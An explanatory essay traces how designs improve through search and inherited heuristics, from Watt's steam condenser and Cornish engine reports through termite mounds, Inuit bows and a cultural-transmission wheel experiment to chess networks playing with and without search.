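Watt first saw that the model was too small. Its cylinder was two inches across, so it had 26 times as much wall for each cubic inch of steam as Smeaton's 52-inch cylinder. The cold jet chilled the brass wall on every stroke, and the next charge of steam had to heat it again. Wood absorbs heat more slowly, so he built a larger model with a wooden cylinder, soaked in linseed oil and baked. It wasted less steam, but wood would not have lasted. He tried injecting more cold water, which gave a better vacuum but wasted far more steam.

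Then he measured the loss. He made a boiler that showed how much water had boiled away, and found that each stroke used several times as much steam as the cylinder could hold. Most of the steam was therefore heating metal. He also passed steam into cold water and found that it could bring about six times its own weight of water to the boil. Puzzled, he asked the chemist Joseph Black, who explained that water absorbs a lot of heat as it turns to steam, without getting hotter, and releases that heat when the steam condenses. Black called this *latent heat*. Watt's result matches modern figures. A kilogram of steam releases about 2,257 kilojoules when it condenses, and heating a kilogram of water from 10 °C to 100 °C takes 377 kilojoules, so the ratio is 6.0.

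Latent heat explained why condensing a little steam took so much cold water. Watt also knew from recent experiments that warm water boils in a vacuum. Water left in the cylinder at 80 °C produces vapour that pushes back against the piston with nearly half the pressure of the air, compared with about 7% at 40 °C. A strong stroke therefore needs a cold cylinder, but the cylinder has to stay as hot as the steam to avoid wasting it. An engine that condenses steam in the cylinder can't meet both requirements.

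Early in 1765 Watt thought of a way to have both. If he opened a pipe from the cylinder to a second vessel that was cold and empty, the steam would rush in and condense, and the cylinder could stay hot. The second vessel would fill with water and air, so he considered draining it through a pipe more than 34 feet long or emptying it with a pump, and chose the pump because it would work anywhere. He could no longer seal the piston with water, which would boil in the hot cylinder, so he would use grease. Cold air would chill the open top of the cylinder, so he would cover it and push the piston down with steam instead of air. He recalled working all this out in a day or two.

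By this account Watt compared only a handful of designs. He measured where the steam was going, and he could rule out every engine that condensed its steam in the cylinder without testing them, because the two requirements conflicted. He worked like the traveller who settles the constraints on a journey before considering any complete plan. How much of this he owed to Black is disputed. His friend John Robison said the condenser was an application of Black's theory. Watt denied that the theory had suggested it, though he credited Black with teaching him to reason and experiment well. Watt was an old man by then and had spent years defending his patent, so he may have remembered the steps as tidier than they were.

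### Eleven years in the workshop

Watt soon had a working model, made from a brass syringe, but his engines did not go into commercial use until 1776. He had too little money, earned his living partly by surveying canals, and lost his first backer to bankruptcy. He also had trouble making a large cylinder round enough to hold a piston tightly without a water seal. John Wilkinson's new machine for boring iron cylinders solved that problem in the mid-1770s, after Watt had partnered with the manufacturer Matthew Boulton.

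Theory had not settled the details, either. Rolt and Allen note that the boilers on the first Watt engines were too small, and that Watt then worked out how much heated surface a cylinder needs. In a 1769 letter he described saving steam by closing the valve early and letting the steam expand, but Pole found that Watt did not use this method for economy until 1776.

Watt's pumping engines had a duty of 18 million at first and later 26 million, about 2.75 times Smeaton's best. They sold especially well in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal had to come by sea. At Dolcoath mine, according to Grace's Guide, a Watt engine worked for five years beside two of the older kind, one with a cylinder of the same width. Mine owners paid Boulton and Watt a third of what they saved on coal. The partners also used their patent to block other people's improvements, which Nuvolari considers highly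 damaging to progress. Jonathan Hornblower, for instance, built an engine in 1781 that used the steam twice, in two cylinders, but could not develop it freely.

### Monthly reports in Cornwall

When Watt's patent expired in 1800, Cornish mines stopped ordering engines from his firm and, for about ten years, neglected the ones they had. In 1811 a group of mine managers decided to publish the design, working methods and duty of the engines every month. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected colleague, to collect the figures. His reports showed everyone which engines did best and put the engineers into open competition.

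In 1812 Richard Trevithick built an engine that combined Watt's condenser with steam at high pressure, and he let anyone copy it. High pressure made Watt's idea of expansion much more useful. Suppose the valve closes when the piston has gone a third of the way. The steam already in the cylinder keeps pushing as it expands to three times its volume, with a pressure that falls as the volume grows. If we ignore losses, the same steam does

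1 + ln 3 ≈ 2.1

times as much work as it would without expanding. Steam that starts near air pressure soon becomes too weak to move the load, but steam that starts at several times air pressure can expand a long way and still push.

| Engine | Duty (millions of pounds raised one foot per bushel) |
|---|---|
| Best that Smeaton found on Tyneside | 7.44 |
| Smeaton's engine at Long Benton, 1772 | 9.45 |
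| Watt's first pumping engines | 18 |
| Watt's mature design | 26 |
| Cornish engines around 1821, average | 28 |
| Cornish engines around 1821, best | 47 |
| Cornish engines by 1844, average | over 50 |
| Cornish engines by 1844, best | over 100 |

Nuvolari takes these figures from Pole and later historians, and counts a bushel as 84 pounds of coal. Cornish engineers often counted 94. Correcting for this would lower their figures by about a tenth relative to Smeaton's, but the improvement is still very large.

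Pole could not say who was responsible for most of the improvement. Engineers used higher pressures, closed the valve earlier, gave boilers more surface, reduced friction in the pumps and guarded against heat loss, all so gradually that nobody could date the steps. Nuvolari calls this *collective invention*, the economist Robert Allen's term for cases where competing firms share technical information and each makes small improvements to a common design. Between 1750 and 1852 Cornish engineers took out only 14 of Britain's 873 steam-engine patents, six of them after the reports began.

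They had good reasons to share. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved anywhere in the district. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and a high published duty helped an engineer get the next job. Many people also still resented Boulton and Watt's monopoly.

In Nuvolari's account, theory gave these engineers little help. So many things affected an engine's performance that they could only compare existing engines and make small changes to the better ones. Each reported engine was in effect a candidate in a search, with its performance published. Some engineers, such as Arthur Woolf, continued to build engines with two cylinders after most had settled on one. Nuvolari suggests that this variety kept the district from getting stuck with a design that no single small change could improve, which is the danger in Smeaton's method.

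It is harder to tell how much the reports themselves contributed. They began at almost the same time as Trevithick's engine, after a decade of neglect, so part of the early gain may have come from high-pressure steam and ordinary repairs. Engineers whose careers depended on the duty also had reason to make it look good. After the 1850s average duty slowly fell, though the reports continued until 1904. Copper mining was declining by then, and mines were ordering fewer new engines. Sharing results evidently helped only while people were building new engines and could apply what they learned.

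### Selection without breeding

The LessWrong commenter pointed out that nobody bred steam engineers. But builders copied, varied and kept engine designs for about 130 years, from the Dudley engine to the best Cornish ones. Much of the progress did not require exceptional minds. Smeaton multiplied the best duty by about 1.27, Watt by 2.75 and the Cornish engineers by 3.8. Pole could not identify individual contributions to the Cornish gain, which was the largest. Many of the Cornish engineers were improving engines they could not fully explain. The next section describes an experiment with wheels that tests how far people can get this way.

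The commenter's case is strongest at the beginning of the engine's history. An engine that nearly works can't drain a mine, so nobody would have copied one. Newcomen and Calley spent ten years or more on an engine that could not yet pay for itself, because they could imagine what it would do if it worked. Savery's pump might have been a useful halfway stage, since people did use it for fountains and houses, and Howes thinks someone could eventually have turned it into an engine like Newcomen's. But nobody knows of a series of small, profitable steps from one to the other.

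Watt's condenser is hard to explain by copying alone. Builders had been reproducing Newcomen's engine for more than fifty years, with many small changes, but they still condensed steam in the cylinder. One possible halfway stage seems to have come only after Watt's condenser. Some builders fitted a small pot below the cylinder and sprayed the cold water into that, which kept some of it away from the hot metal. Any builder might have thought of this, since it needed only a slight change to the old design, but Boulton and Watt regarded it as an infringement of their patent.

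Even in Cornwall, engineers chose changes in directions that had already worked, towards higher pressure, earlier closing of the valve and less waste of heat. A blind change is as likely to make a boiler worse as better. Natural selection makes up for this with enormous numbers of offspring, but Cornish engineers had only the engines that their mines needed, each of them expensive. Building on earlier successes let them more than double the best duty in little over twenty years. Each engineer could start from the best results of all the others and had to think of only one or two changes worth trying next.

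## Improvement without understanding: termite mounds and an experiment with wheels

Cornish engineers at least knew they were trying to improve their engines, but termites probably don't know even that much about their mounds. Some species build mounds up to eight metres high, although each insect is less than a centimetre long and no termite seems to have a plan of the whole mound.

The African termite *Macrotermes bellicosus*, one of the best-studied builders, depends on a fungus it grows inside its nest. The fungus does best at about 30 °C, in damp air with little carbon dioxide. A large colony needs at least 1,200 litres of fresh air a day, yet its mound has no visible openings. *Thermoregulation and ventilation of termite mounds* (Korb, 2003) explains how air moves through the species' savanna mounds in Côte d'Ivoire. These mounds have tall ridges with narrow channels just beneath the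 surface. By day the sun warms the ridges, and the air in the channels rises and draws stale air out of the nest. Carbon dioxide escapes through the porous walls. At night the mound's surface becomes cooler than the nest, so warm air rises through a central shaft instead, and less carbon dioxide escapes.

*Termite mound architecture and climate control* (Karibi-Botoye, Theraulaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ventilation powered by the sun as the most widely accepted explanation of how air moves through termite mounds, and direct measurements of airflow support it. Large savanna mounds also keep the nest within 2 °C of the same temperature all year, while the air outside varies by about 35 °C.

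### Where to drop a pellet

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed in the 1950s that termites coordinate their work through the building itself, a process he named *stigmergy*. When one worker drops a pellet of soil, the changed surface makes others more likely to drop pellets there. Many researchers thought that termites add a scent to the soil that prompts other workers to add more. But according to *A growth model driven by curvature reproduces geometric features*, there is little evidence for such a scent, and the proposed scents often vary with how wet the soil is.

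In *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* (2024), Facchini, Rathery and colleagues looked for the trigger in another species, *Coptotermes gestroi*. They gave each group of 50 workers and 5 soldiers a disk of moist clay five centimetres wide. Most disks had either two small clay pillars or a low wall in the middle. The researchers heated loose pellets to remove any scent, scattered them on the clay, and photographed the termites for at least a day.

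The workers picked up pellets all over the disk but dropped them mainly on the tips of the pillars and around the disk's edge. A pillar's tip is both its highest and its most sharply curved part. The wall was equally high along its length, but in 7 of 11 trials the termites built mostly at the two ends of its top edge, so curvature seemed to matter more than height. But the disk's edge would feel almost flat to a termite, so curvature could not easily explain the building there.

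The places where the termites built all lose water quickly. Facchini and colleagues showed this by wetting identical disks, which had no termites, with a baking soda solution that leaves a white crust where water evaporates. The crusts formed in the same places where termites had built on the other disks. Water evaporates from each patch of a small wet ball at a rate inversely proportional to the ball's radius, so a tip with a radius of one millimetre dries about four times as fast as a bump with a radius of four millimetres. If termites drop pellets where the surface dries fastest, a small bump collects pellets, stays sharply curved as it grows and becomes a pillar.

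This is a heuristic because a worker can follow it without comparing possible pillars or nests. However, Facchini and colleagues tested only the early stages of building, in a species that usually nests underground and builds a scaffold of pillars. They also can't completely rule out scents. A freshly dropped wet pellet would attract others through its moisture, which an observer could easily mistake for the effect of a scent. *Heuristic rules for cooperative transport in wood ant nest maintenance*, a more recent study of ants, still describes termites as placing material by smell.

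Nobody has yet explained a whole ventilated mound in this way. Korb wrote in 2003 that simple rules could account for pillars and walls but not for the mound's overall shape. More than twenty years later, Karibi-Botoye and colleagues write that the exact behaviour behind mound-building still needs research.

### When the shade disappears

*M. bellicosus* also lives in strips of forest along rivers, where the air is cooler. There it builds domes with thick walls and few ridges, which hold heat better but let out less carbon dioxide. Too much carbon dioxide slows the fungus, which then produces less heat, so thicker walls help only up to a point. Forest nests are about 2 °C too cool, and their colonies leave fewer offspring than savanna colonies.

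Korb and Linsenmair cut down the trees that shaded some forest mounds, an experiment they reported in 1998 in *The effects of temperature on the architecture and distribution of Macrotermes bellicosus*. As the surroundings warmed, the termites rebuilt their mounds with more complex surfaces, until the mounds resembled those in the savanna. The level of carbon dioxide in the nests fell.

An engineer who did this would probably have compared the two designs and switched to the better one. The termites' response is search-like, but nothing suggests that any of them compared designs. Facchini and colleagues suggest that differences in evaporation, caused by air currents, heat or the building material, could explain much of the variety among termite nests. Warmer air might therefore lead termites to build ridges without any change in their rules, though nobody has shown that this happened in the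 forest.

The rules also have limits. The species doesn't live in dense forest, where a mound probably can't be both warm enough and airy enough. Changing the trees alters the conditions but not the termites' goal, and their ancestors must often have encountered both sun and shade. No experiment has shown termites building for a new goal.

Natural selection produced these rules through trial and error in living colonies. Fungus-growing termites have existed for tens of millions of years. If a generation of colonies takes ten years, 30 million years allow three million generations, each with many colonies that failed. People who moved from Africa to the Arctic had far less time, and by most accounts they adapted mainly by changing their tools and habits, with only small genetic changes.

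### A bow made from poor wood

In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich point out that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals that don't learn from one another. Culture changed how fast useful designs could develop. In *The cultural niche* (2011), they argue that people live in so many environments because each generation learns from the last and keeps small improvements, often without understanding why they work. Vendrov makes a similar claim in the LessWrong exchange, that humans owe their success to accumulated knowledge.

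One of their examples is the bow that the Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic used to hunt caribou. A hunter had to shoot from far away, so the bow had to be powerful. The simplest powerful bow is long and made of dense, springy wood such as yew. The Inuit had only driftwood (mainly spruce) and pieces of horn and antler, so they had to make short bows, which bend more sharply and break more easily.

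A little mechanics shows why this is a hard problem. When a limb of thickness *t* bends into a curve of radius *R*, its outer surface stretches by a fraction of roughly

t / 2R

A limb 1.5 cm thick stretches by 1% when it bends to a radius of 75 cm, and by 1.5% at 50 cm, which may be enough to snap it. Thinning the limb to 1 cm brings the stretch at 50 cm back to 1%. But stiffness depends on the cube of the thickness, so the thinner limb is only about 30% as stiff. To restore the original stiffness by width alone, the bowyer would have to make the limb 3.4 times as wide.

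The Inuit bow deals with these difficulties all at once. Its limbs are thin from front to back, wide near the centre and narrower towards the tips. They curve away from the archer before the bow is strung, which lets the bow store more energy. Wood, horn and antler resist squeezing better than stretching, so the makers lashed a web of sinew, which is strong under tension, along the side that stretches when the bow is drawn. Bowyers elsewhere glued the sinew on, but the Inuit probably had no glue that would hold in the cold and damp.

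Nobody knows how many makers worked this out or how much they understood. A thin limb without extra width would be weak, and a thicker one might break, so a bowyer who changed one feature at a time could have missed the good combinations, just as Smeaton could have with his engines. On the cultural view, hunters could copy bows that shot well without knowing the mechanics, and some accidental or experimental differences would spread.

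### Improvising in the Arctic

John Tooby and Irven DeVore, and later Steven Pinker, gave individual reasoning a larger role, arguing that humans occupy a *cognitive niche*. Plants and prey evolve defences over many generations, but a person who understands cause and effect can invent a trap or remove a poison within a lifetime. Boyd and colleagues quote Pinker's description of such plans as "deployed, tested, and fine-tuned by feedback in the lifetime of individuals". People who work this way are searching among candidate plans, first in a mental model and then in the world.

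Pinker and his allies accept that people learn from one another, and Boyd and colleagues accept that people probably plan and reason better than chimpanzees. The two sides disagree over whether individual reasoning could produce something like the Inuit bow without a long accumulation of improvements.

Boyd and colleagues' first piece of evidence is the fate of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find a sea route north of Canada. Its ships became trapped in the ice near King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. The crew had a large library, food for three years and about two years to learn how to live there, but they all died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothes, hunt seals and drive dogs, and his crew survived.

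However, Franklin's men were sick as well as ignorant. They had scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and more than a hundred men are hard to feed by hunting. Their deaths show that intelligence alone didn't save them, but they don't show what a small, healthy group could have invented with more time.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. An epidemic in the 1820s seems to have killed many of the older people who knew how to make important tools, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about forty years, the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered these things but could not make them. When visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced them in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow.

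Before the visitors came, the Polar Inuit knew such tools were possible, and many of them must have seen them in use, but they still did not manage to remake them. They were a small group with few chances to experiment and little food to spare. Search may have failed because a kayak is too hard to reinvent or because the group could not make enough attempts. Either way, they depended on work earlier people had done.

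Some inherited practices even contradict what a sensible person would conclude from experience. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by soaking and toasting the root. As *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains, amounts too small to taste can still do serious harm over many years. A cook who skipped a step would save time, taste nothing wrong and probably see no one fall ill. Individual trial and error would therefore favour the shortcut, even though a family that kept to the full recipe without knowing why would be better off.

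### Five people and a wheel

Historical cases can't show what each toolmaker understood. Researchers at the Catholic University of Lille therefore designed an experiment, published in 2019, to measure both the quality of a device and its makers' understanding of it. The device was a four-spoked wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, so there were 12⁴, or 20,736, possible wheels.

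The wheel is easier to spin when its weights are close to the axle. But moving the top and right-hand weights outward puts the centre of mass higher and to one side, which gives the wheel a better start. The fastest wheels are a compromise between these two effects.

Students worked in chains of five, with five attempts each. In each attempt, they used a computer to position the weights, then watched the wheel roll and saw its speed. Before starting, each student after the first saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. The researchers paid students partly for their own wheels and partly for their successor's, which gave them a reason to pass on good ones.

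After the last attempt, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there would be no difference. Five pairs tested whether the student understood the effect of the weights' distance from the axle, and five tested whether they understood the effect of the position of the centre of mass. Someone who guessed at random would get 3.3 right on average. The table gives the averages for 14 chains.

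| | First student in the chain | Fifth student |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the last wheel (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Correct answers out of ten | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The average time to roll a metre fell from about 29 seconds for the first students in the chains to 25 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel would take about 23.4 seconds, so the chains closed more than 70% of the initial gap. But the fifth students understood the wheel no better than the first.

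To test whether people need to explain things to one another to improve their understanding, the researchers ran another 14 chains in which each student also wrote a short theory for the next, beginning "The wheel covers the distance faster when". Speeds rose at about the same rate as before. Understanding hardly changed, though fifth students who had received a theory did slightly better on the test than those who had not.

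Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a correct point only about the distance of the weights from the axle, 17 only about the centre of mass, 6 about both, and 18 about neither. Students who inherited one correct point understood that point better and the other worse. A partly correct theory can guide a search but also limit it, and these students tried a narrower range of wheels. Those who read that weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they seldom saw what an unbalanced one could do.

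### How much did the students search?

The result shows that people can improve a device without a better theory of it, but not that they can do so without search. Every student searched through candidates by proposing five wheels and testing them on a real track rather than in a mental model, and could keep the features of the fastest. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* notes more generally that learning is rarely purely social or purely individual, and usually combines other people's help with a person's own trial and error.

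The students also drew on intuition when they guessed. Their wheels usually had the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where it helps, and the researchers thought these intuitions had certainly speeded up the improvement. They could not tell whether the intuitions came from an inborn sense of how objects move, experience with similar objects or school.

The problem was also small, with only 20,736 possible wheels. Someone who tried 25 at random and kept the fastest would, on average, have a wheel better than 96% of them. We can't tell how much of the rise in speed this explains without knowing how the speeds of all the wheels vary, but 25 random attempts clearly help a lot. If a bow had ten features with 12 settings each, there would be about 62 billion possible bows, and nobody could rely on luck to that extent. The researchers chose an easy problem to give students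 the best chance of understanding it, but this also made the wheel easier to improve without understanding.

The experiment also can't show whether a chain of five students does better than one student with the same number of trials, because no student had 25 attempts in a row. It does show that a new student can continue from two inherited examples.

The test of understanding leaves some room for doubt. Each student spent only about 20 minutes on the task, while a craftsman may work with the same materials for decades. The results were compatible with a gain in understanding of up to a quarter of a point per student, which adds up to one more correct answer over the whole chain. A person may also know how to adjust a wheel without being able to judge between two pictures of wheels.

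François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, French psychologists, think the cultural view neglects *technical reasoning*, the ability to work out how objects will act on one another. People may use it without being able to put it into words, and they may need it even to copy a tool, because someone copying a tool has to see which features matter. In 2021 Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that understanding rose as the wheels got faster. This weakens any general claim that understanding stays the same while a technology improves. It doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement, because people who inherit better wheels also have better examples to learn from.

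Real bow makers seem to fall between the two extremes. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania, who make their own bows, what makes a bow shoot well. The hunters understood some of the principles but not others. They could have used what they knew to choose some changes and relied on tradition for the rest.

Tradition can improve a tool without anyone understanding how it works, but even partial understanding can make improvement much faster. Suppose a bowyer tries two changes a year and only one blind change in fifty is an improvement. Improvements will then come once every 25 years on average. If a rough idea of how bows work raises the chance to one in five, they will come every two and a half years, or ten times as often.

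### Choosing whom to copy

Culture can pass on methods of thinking as well as objects. In 2022 Bill Thompson and colleagues asked 3,450 people to sort a hidden sequence of numbers, with solutions passed from one generation of participants to the next over 12 generations. One simple way to sort a row is to compare two neighbours, swap them and step back if they are in the wrong order, and move forward if they are not. Working out a reliable procedure like this is hard when the numbers are hidden, and few people did it. Some who did rediscovered methods that computer scientists already use.

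Complex and effective methods survived when people could choose their teachers. Otherwise, these methods often died out, and people ended up with worse ones that were easier to learn.

A made-up example shows why choosing whom to copy matters so much. Suppose 5% of people know a good method, and a learner who sees it picks it up 80% of the time. If everyone learns from a random teacher, the share falls to 4% in the next generation and keeps falling. If each learner can see the results of five random teachers and copies the best, the chance that at least one of the five knows the method is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Since 80% of the learners who see it pick it up, the share rises to 18% in the next generation and to about 50% in the one after. A method that one person found can spread this way to many people, most of whom could not have found it themselves.

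The learners still compare candidates, but the candidates are teachers, whom they can compare by score alone. This takes much less effort than comparing sorting methods, which a learner would first have to invent. Someone who has learned a good procedure can also apply it to new sequences, so learners in this case acquire through culture something more general than a memorised answer.

Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, describe whole communities as *collective brains*. They argue that invention depends on how many people are exchanging ideas, how well connected they are and how much they differ. A larger group has more lucky accidents and more insights, and is less likely to lose a skill when a few experts die, as happened among the Polar Inuit. People in a large, varied group will therefore seem more creative than equally able people in a small one. They also point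 to inventions that more than one person made independently, such as calculus and the telephone, as a sign that the ideas they needed were already circulating.

They cite a study of American patents from 1880 to 1940 as evidence. Counties with more people produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger where surnames were more varied, the study's proxy for varied backgrounds. Inventive people might have moved to such places, but people with the same surname also patented more in the more diverse counties. To separate cause from effect, the study also used the partly accidental arrival of immigrants, who often settled where railways happened to run. Patents are an imperfect measure of invention, since the Cornish engineers shared improvements without patenting them.

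More contact isn't always better, because if everyone hears of an early success at once, they may all copy it and abandon alternatives that could have become better with more work. Henrich and Muthukrishna's example is the electric car, which made up over a third of American car production in 1900 and almost vanished after Henry Ford's cheap Model T appeared in 1908. The example is less clear than the principle, since nobody knows how much sooner good batteries would have come if electric cars had stayed popular.

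Henrich and Muthukrishna want to replace what they call "the myth of the heroic brain". They have strong evidence about where inventions are likely to happen, but less about what the inventor does. A person still has to notice that two ideas fit together, and a crowded town only makes it more likely that both ideas will reach the same person.

### Trial and error inside one head

Bramley, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Local Search and the Evolution of World Models*, argue that an individual mind also develops new ideas through a process much like evolution. They suggest that a person makes a small random change to their current theory of how something works and tends to keep the change if the new version explains more, since nobody can list every possible theory and pick the best.

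A student in the wheel experiment might begin with the theory that all four weights should be close to the axle. A small change turns this into "all except the top one", which is one way to give the wheel a better start. If the next trial goes well, the student keeps the new theory and changes it again. A theory put together at random would nearly always be nonsense, just as a large random change to an animal's genes would probably kill it.

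Bramley and colleagues base their models of this process on programs that write other programs. Such a program represents a theory as a branching structure, cuts off a branch and grows a random replacement. It keeps the new theory if it fits the evidence better, and sometimes even if it fits worse, which can help when no single change would improve the current theory. Some versions also store useful pieces so that later changes can insert them whole. The stored pieces resemble a chess player's chunks, and storing them is a form of amortisation, because each discovery shortens the next search.

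The idea goes back to the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that any process that seems cleverer than blind trial and error relies on the results of earlier trial and error. His example was eyesight, which lets an animal avoid obstacles it would otherwise have to find by bumping into them. But eyes themselves came from a long series of blind variations that natural selection kept. On this view, foresight is real but works only in familiar situations, so a thinker has to guess in new ones.

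If this is right, people and termite lineages improve their designs by a similar process, and differ mainly in how long a trial takes. A person can alter a theory in seconds, but making a bow takes days, and a termite colony takes years to succeed or fail. It would also mean that candidate search is central to human invention, even when people consider small changes one at a time.

The argument is mostly theoretical, however. Bramley and colleagues think it can explain why people stay too close to their first guess and favour evidence for what they already believe, but psychologists have other explanations for both habits. It is also hard to show that a change was random, because an idea that seems to come from nowhere may come from knowledge the thinker can't report, as with the fire officer's sixth sense.

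Dietrich (2025), in *Mechanisms of Change and Creativity in Nature and Culture*, puts more weight on foresight. Genetic mutations are blind, in that they are no more likely to occur when they would help. Dietrich argues that human ideas are partly *sighted*, because the brain constantly predicts what will happen and uses those predictions to choose what to try, even on unfamiliar problems. The two views overlap, since Bramley and colleagues accept that experience steers most thinking, and Dietrich accepts that a creative person must try several directions without knowing which is right. The students in Lille used both foresight and trial and error. They tended to put the weight on the side where it would help, but they still had to roll each wheel to find out how fast it was.

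## Chess and StarCraft programs that play without search

Researchers can remove the search from a game program and measure how well the rest of the program plays. A roughly comparable experiment on a student, which they can't run, would be to switch off the student's foresight and see how many more wheels the student would have to roll. Chess is the best game for this test because its strongest programs search heavily and also contain neural networks that can choose moves without searching.

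### How the parts work together

AlphaZero, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with the same design, combine neural networks with a tree search. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, which is high for moves that look promising. A value network estimates how the game will end. In Leela, these are two outputs of a single network.

The tree search uses both. It starts from the position on the board and follows a promising move, then a promising reply, and so on until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated. The value network scores that position, and the program uses the score to update the average result of every move that led there. This counts as one visit to each of those moves. To decide which move to follow next, the program calculates a total for each one:

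Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability from the policy network, n is the number of visits to this move, N is the total number of visits to all the moves, and c is a constant that controls how widely the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 100 visits. An obvious capture has a probability of 0.7, 80 visits and an average result of 0.50, so its total is 0.50 + 0.7 × 10 / 81, or 0.59. An odd-looking sacrifice has a probability of only 0.1, five visits and an average result of 0.55. Its total is 0.55 + 0.1 × 10 / 6, or 0.72, so the next visit goes to the sacrifice. If the sacrifice continues to do well, it will overtake the capture in visits. When the visits run out, the program plays the most visited move.

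This is heuristic search, with the policy network in the role of a chess master's stored patterns. The search can also correct the network's initial ranking of moves, and the programs learn from these corrections. AlphaZero starts with a random network and plays against itself, searching before every move. Its engineers then train the policy network to predict the share of the search's visits each move received, and the value network to predict who won. The improved network guides a better search, which provides better examples for the next round. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chessformer* that adding search to each network makes it a stronger player for the next network to imitate. Each round therefore amortises some of the search by training the network to predict its results.

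### What search adds

AlphaZero and Leela can each play without search in two ways. The program can play the move to which its policy network gives the highest probability, or it can use its value network to score the position after each legal move and play the move that scores best. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, entered both search-free versions of each program in a tournament with the full programs, which ran 400 simulated lines of play per move.

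| Elo rating in the tournament | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

If the difference between two ratings is D, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

Leela's rating is 2858 with search and 2292 with the policy network alone, a difference of 566. The policy network's expected score against the version with search is therefore 1 / (1 + 10^1.415), or about 4% of the points. In a 100-game match, it might draw seven or eight games and lose the rest. The expected score for the version that uses the value network is about 7%.

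Four hundred lines is a small search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), one network is rated 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 when it runs 100,000 searches per move, which take less than five seconds on a home computer's graphics card. The returns diminish, and the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

The leading chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a computer-chess list in April 2026 rated Stockfish, the perennial champion, at 3652 and Leela at 3444. These ratings are not on the same scale as those in the table because they come from games with different opponents and time limits.

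### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how much of a search program's skill a network could learn. They collected about 530 million different positions from 10 million games that people had played on Lichess, a chess website. For each legal move in each position, they gave Stockfish a twentieth of a second to estimate the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would take a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the evaluations.

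The network estimates the chance of winning for each legal move, and the program plays the move with the highest estimate. The program reached a rating of 2895 in blitz (fast games) against people on Lichess. It can't have relied on memory, because nearly every game soon reaches a new position. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data.

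Against engines, the same network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for this. People resign when they are clearly losing, whereas programs play on, which gives the network more chances to make mistakes. People and programs seldom play each other on Lichess, so their ratings may not be comparable. Finally, the network makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may exploit more reliably than people do.

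The network can also fail to finish a game it has already won. If one move leads to checkmate in three and another in five, both have an estimated chance of winning close to 100%, so the network can't distinguish the quicker one. It also has no memory of its previous move, so it may switch from one plan to another and eventually let the opponent escape. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by bringing back some search. When the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99% chance of winning and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, Stockfish chose among them. The network still had to reach these winning positions without help.

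Stockfish, with the same time limit as in the training data, scored 2711 in the tournament, 412 points more than the network. That difference implies that the network would score between 8% and 9% of the points in games against Stockfish. The network had learned much, but not all, of what Stockfish's search could find, and Ruoss and colleagues did not know whether a larger network would match Stockfish.

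The 8,864 days of computing are needed only once. A program that consulted Stockfish in the same way for 40 moves in every game would use as much computing time in about 13 million games. After that, the network would save computing time, if we ignore the time needed to train and run it. The driver's memorised route also replaces repeated work with work done once, but the network can handle positions that nobody has compared beforehand.

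### One pass through Chessformer

The strongest networks now do better with much less computation. Chessformer, designed by Monroe and colleagues, represents each square of the board with its own set of numbers and can adjust how squares affect one another as the game changes. They trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that Leela played against itself, in which Leela searched 600 positions before each move.

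A single pass through this Chessformer network produces a probability for every move, and the program plays the most probable one. Its rating is 2374, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues, and it needs about one fifty-sixth as much computation per move. If the program instead uses Chessformer to score the position after every legal move, its rating rises to 2466, but it needs about 20 times as much computation as a single pass. With a rating 92 points higher, it would be expected to score about 63% in games against the single-pass version.

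Chessformer also added more than 100 points to the full Leela program, which then beat Stockfish in several tournaments. Search therefore remains useful as networks improve, because better suggestions and evaluations improve the search too.

### Does scoring every legal move count as search?

Ruoss and colleagues say their program plays without explicit search, but it compares every legal move before choosing one. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so this is a small search over candidates. Vendrov thought a person directly evaluates about the same number.

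But it doesn't follow any line of play. Its network takes the current position and a move, and estimates the chance of winning without the program working out the resulting position. Chessformer's slower version evaluates the position after each possible move, so it looks one move ahead. Neither program examines the opponent's possible replies. They resemble the driver who scored three roads at each junction, and can go wrong in the same way.

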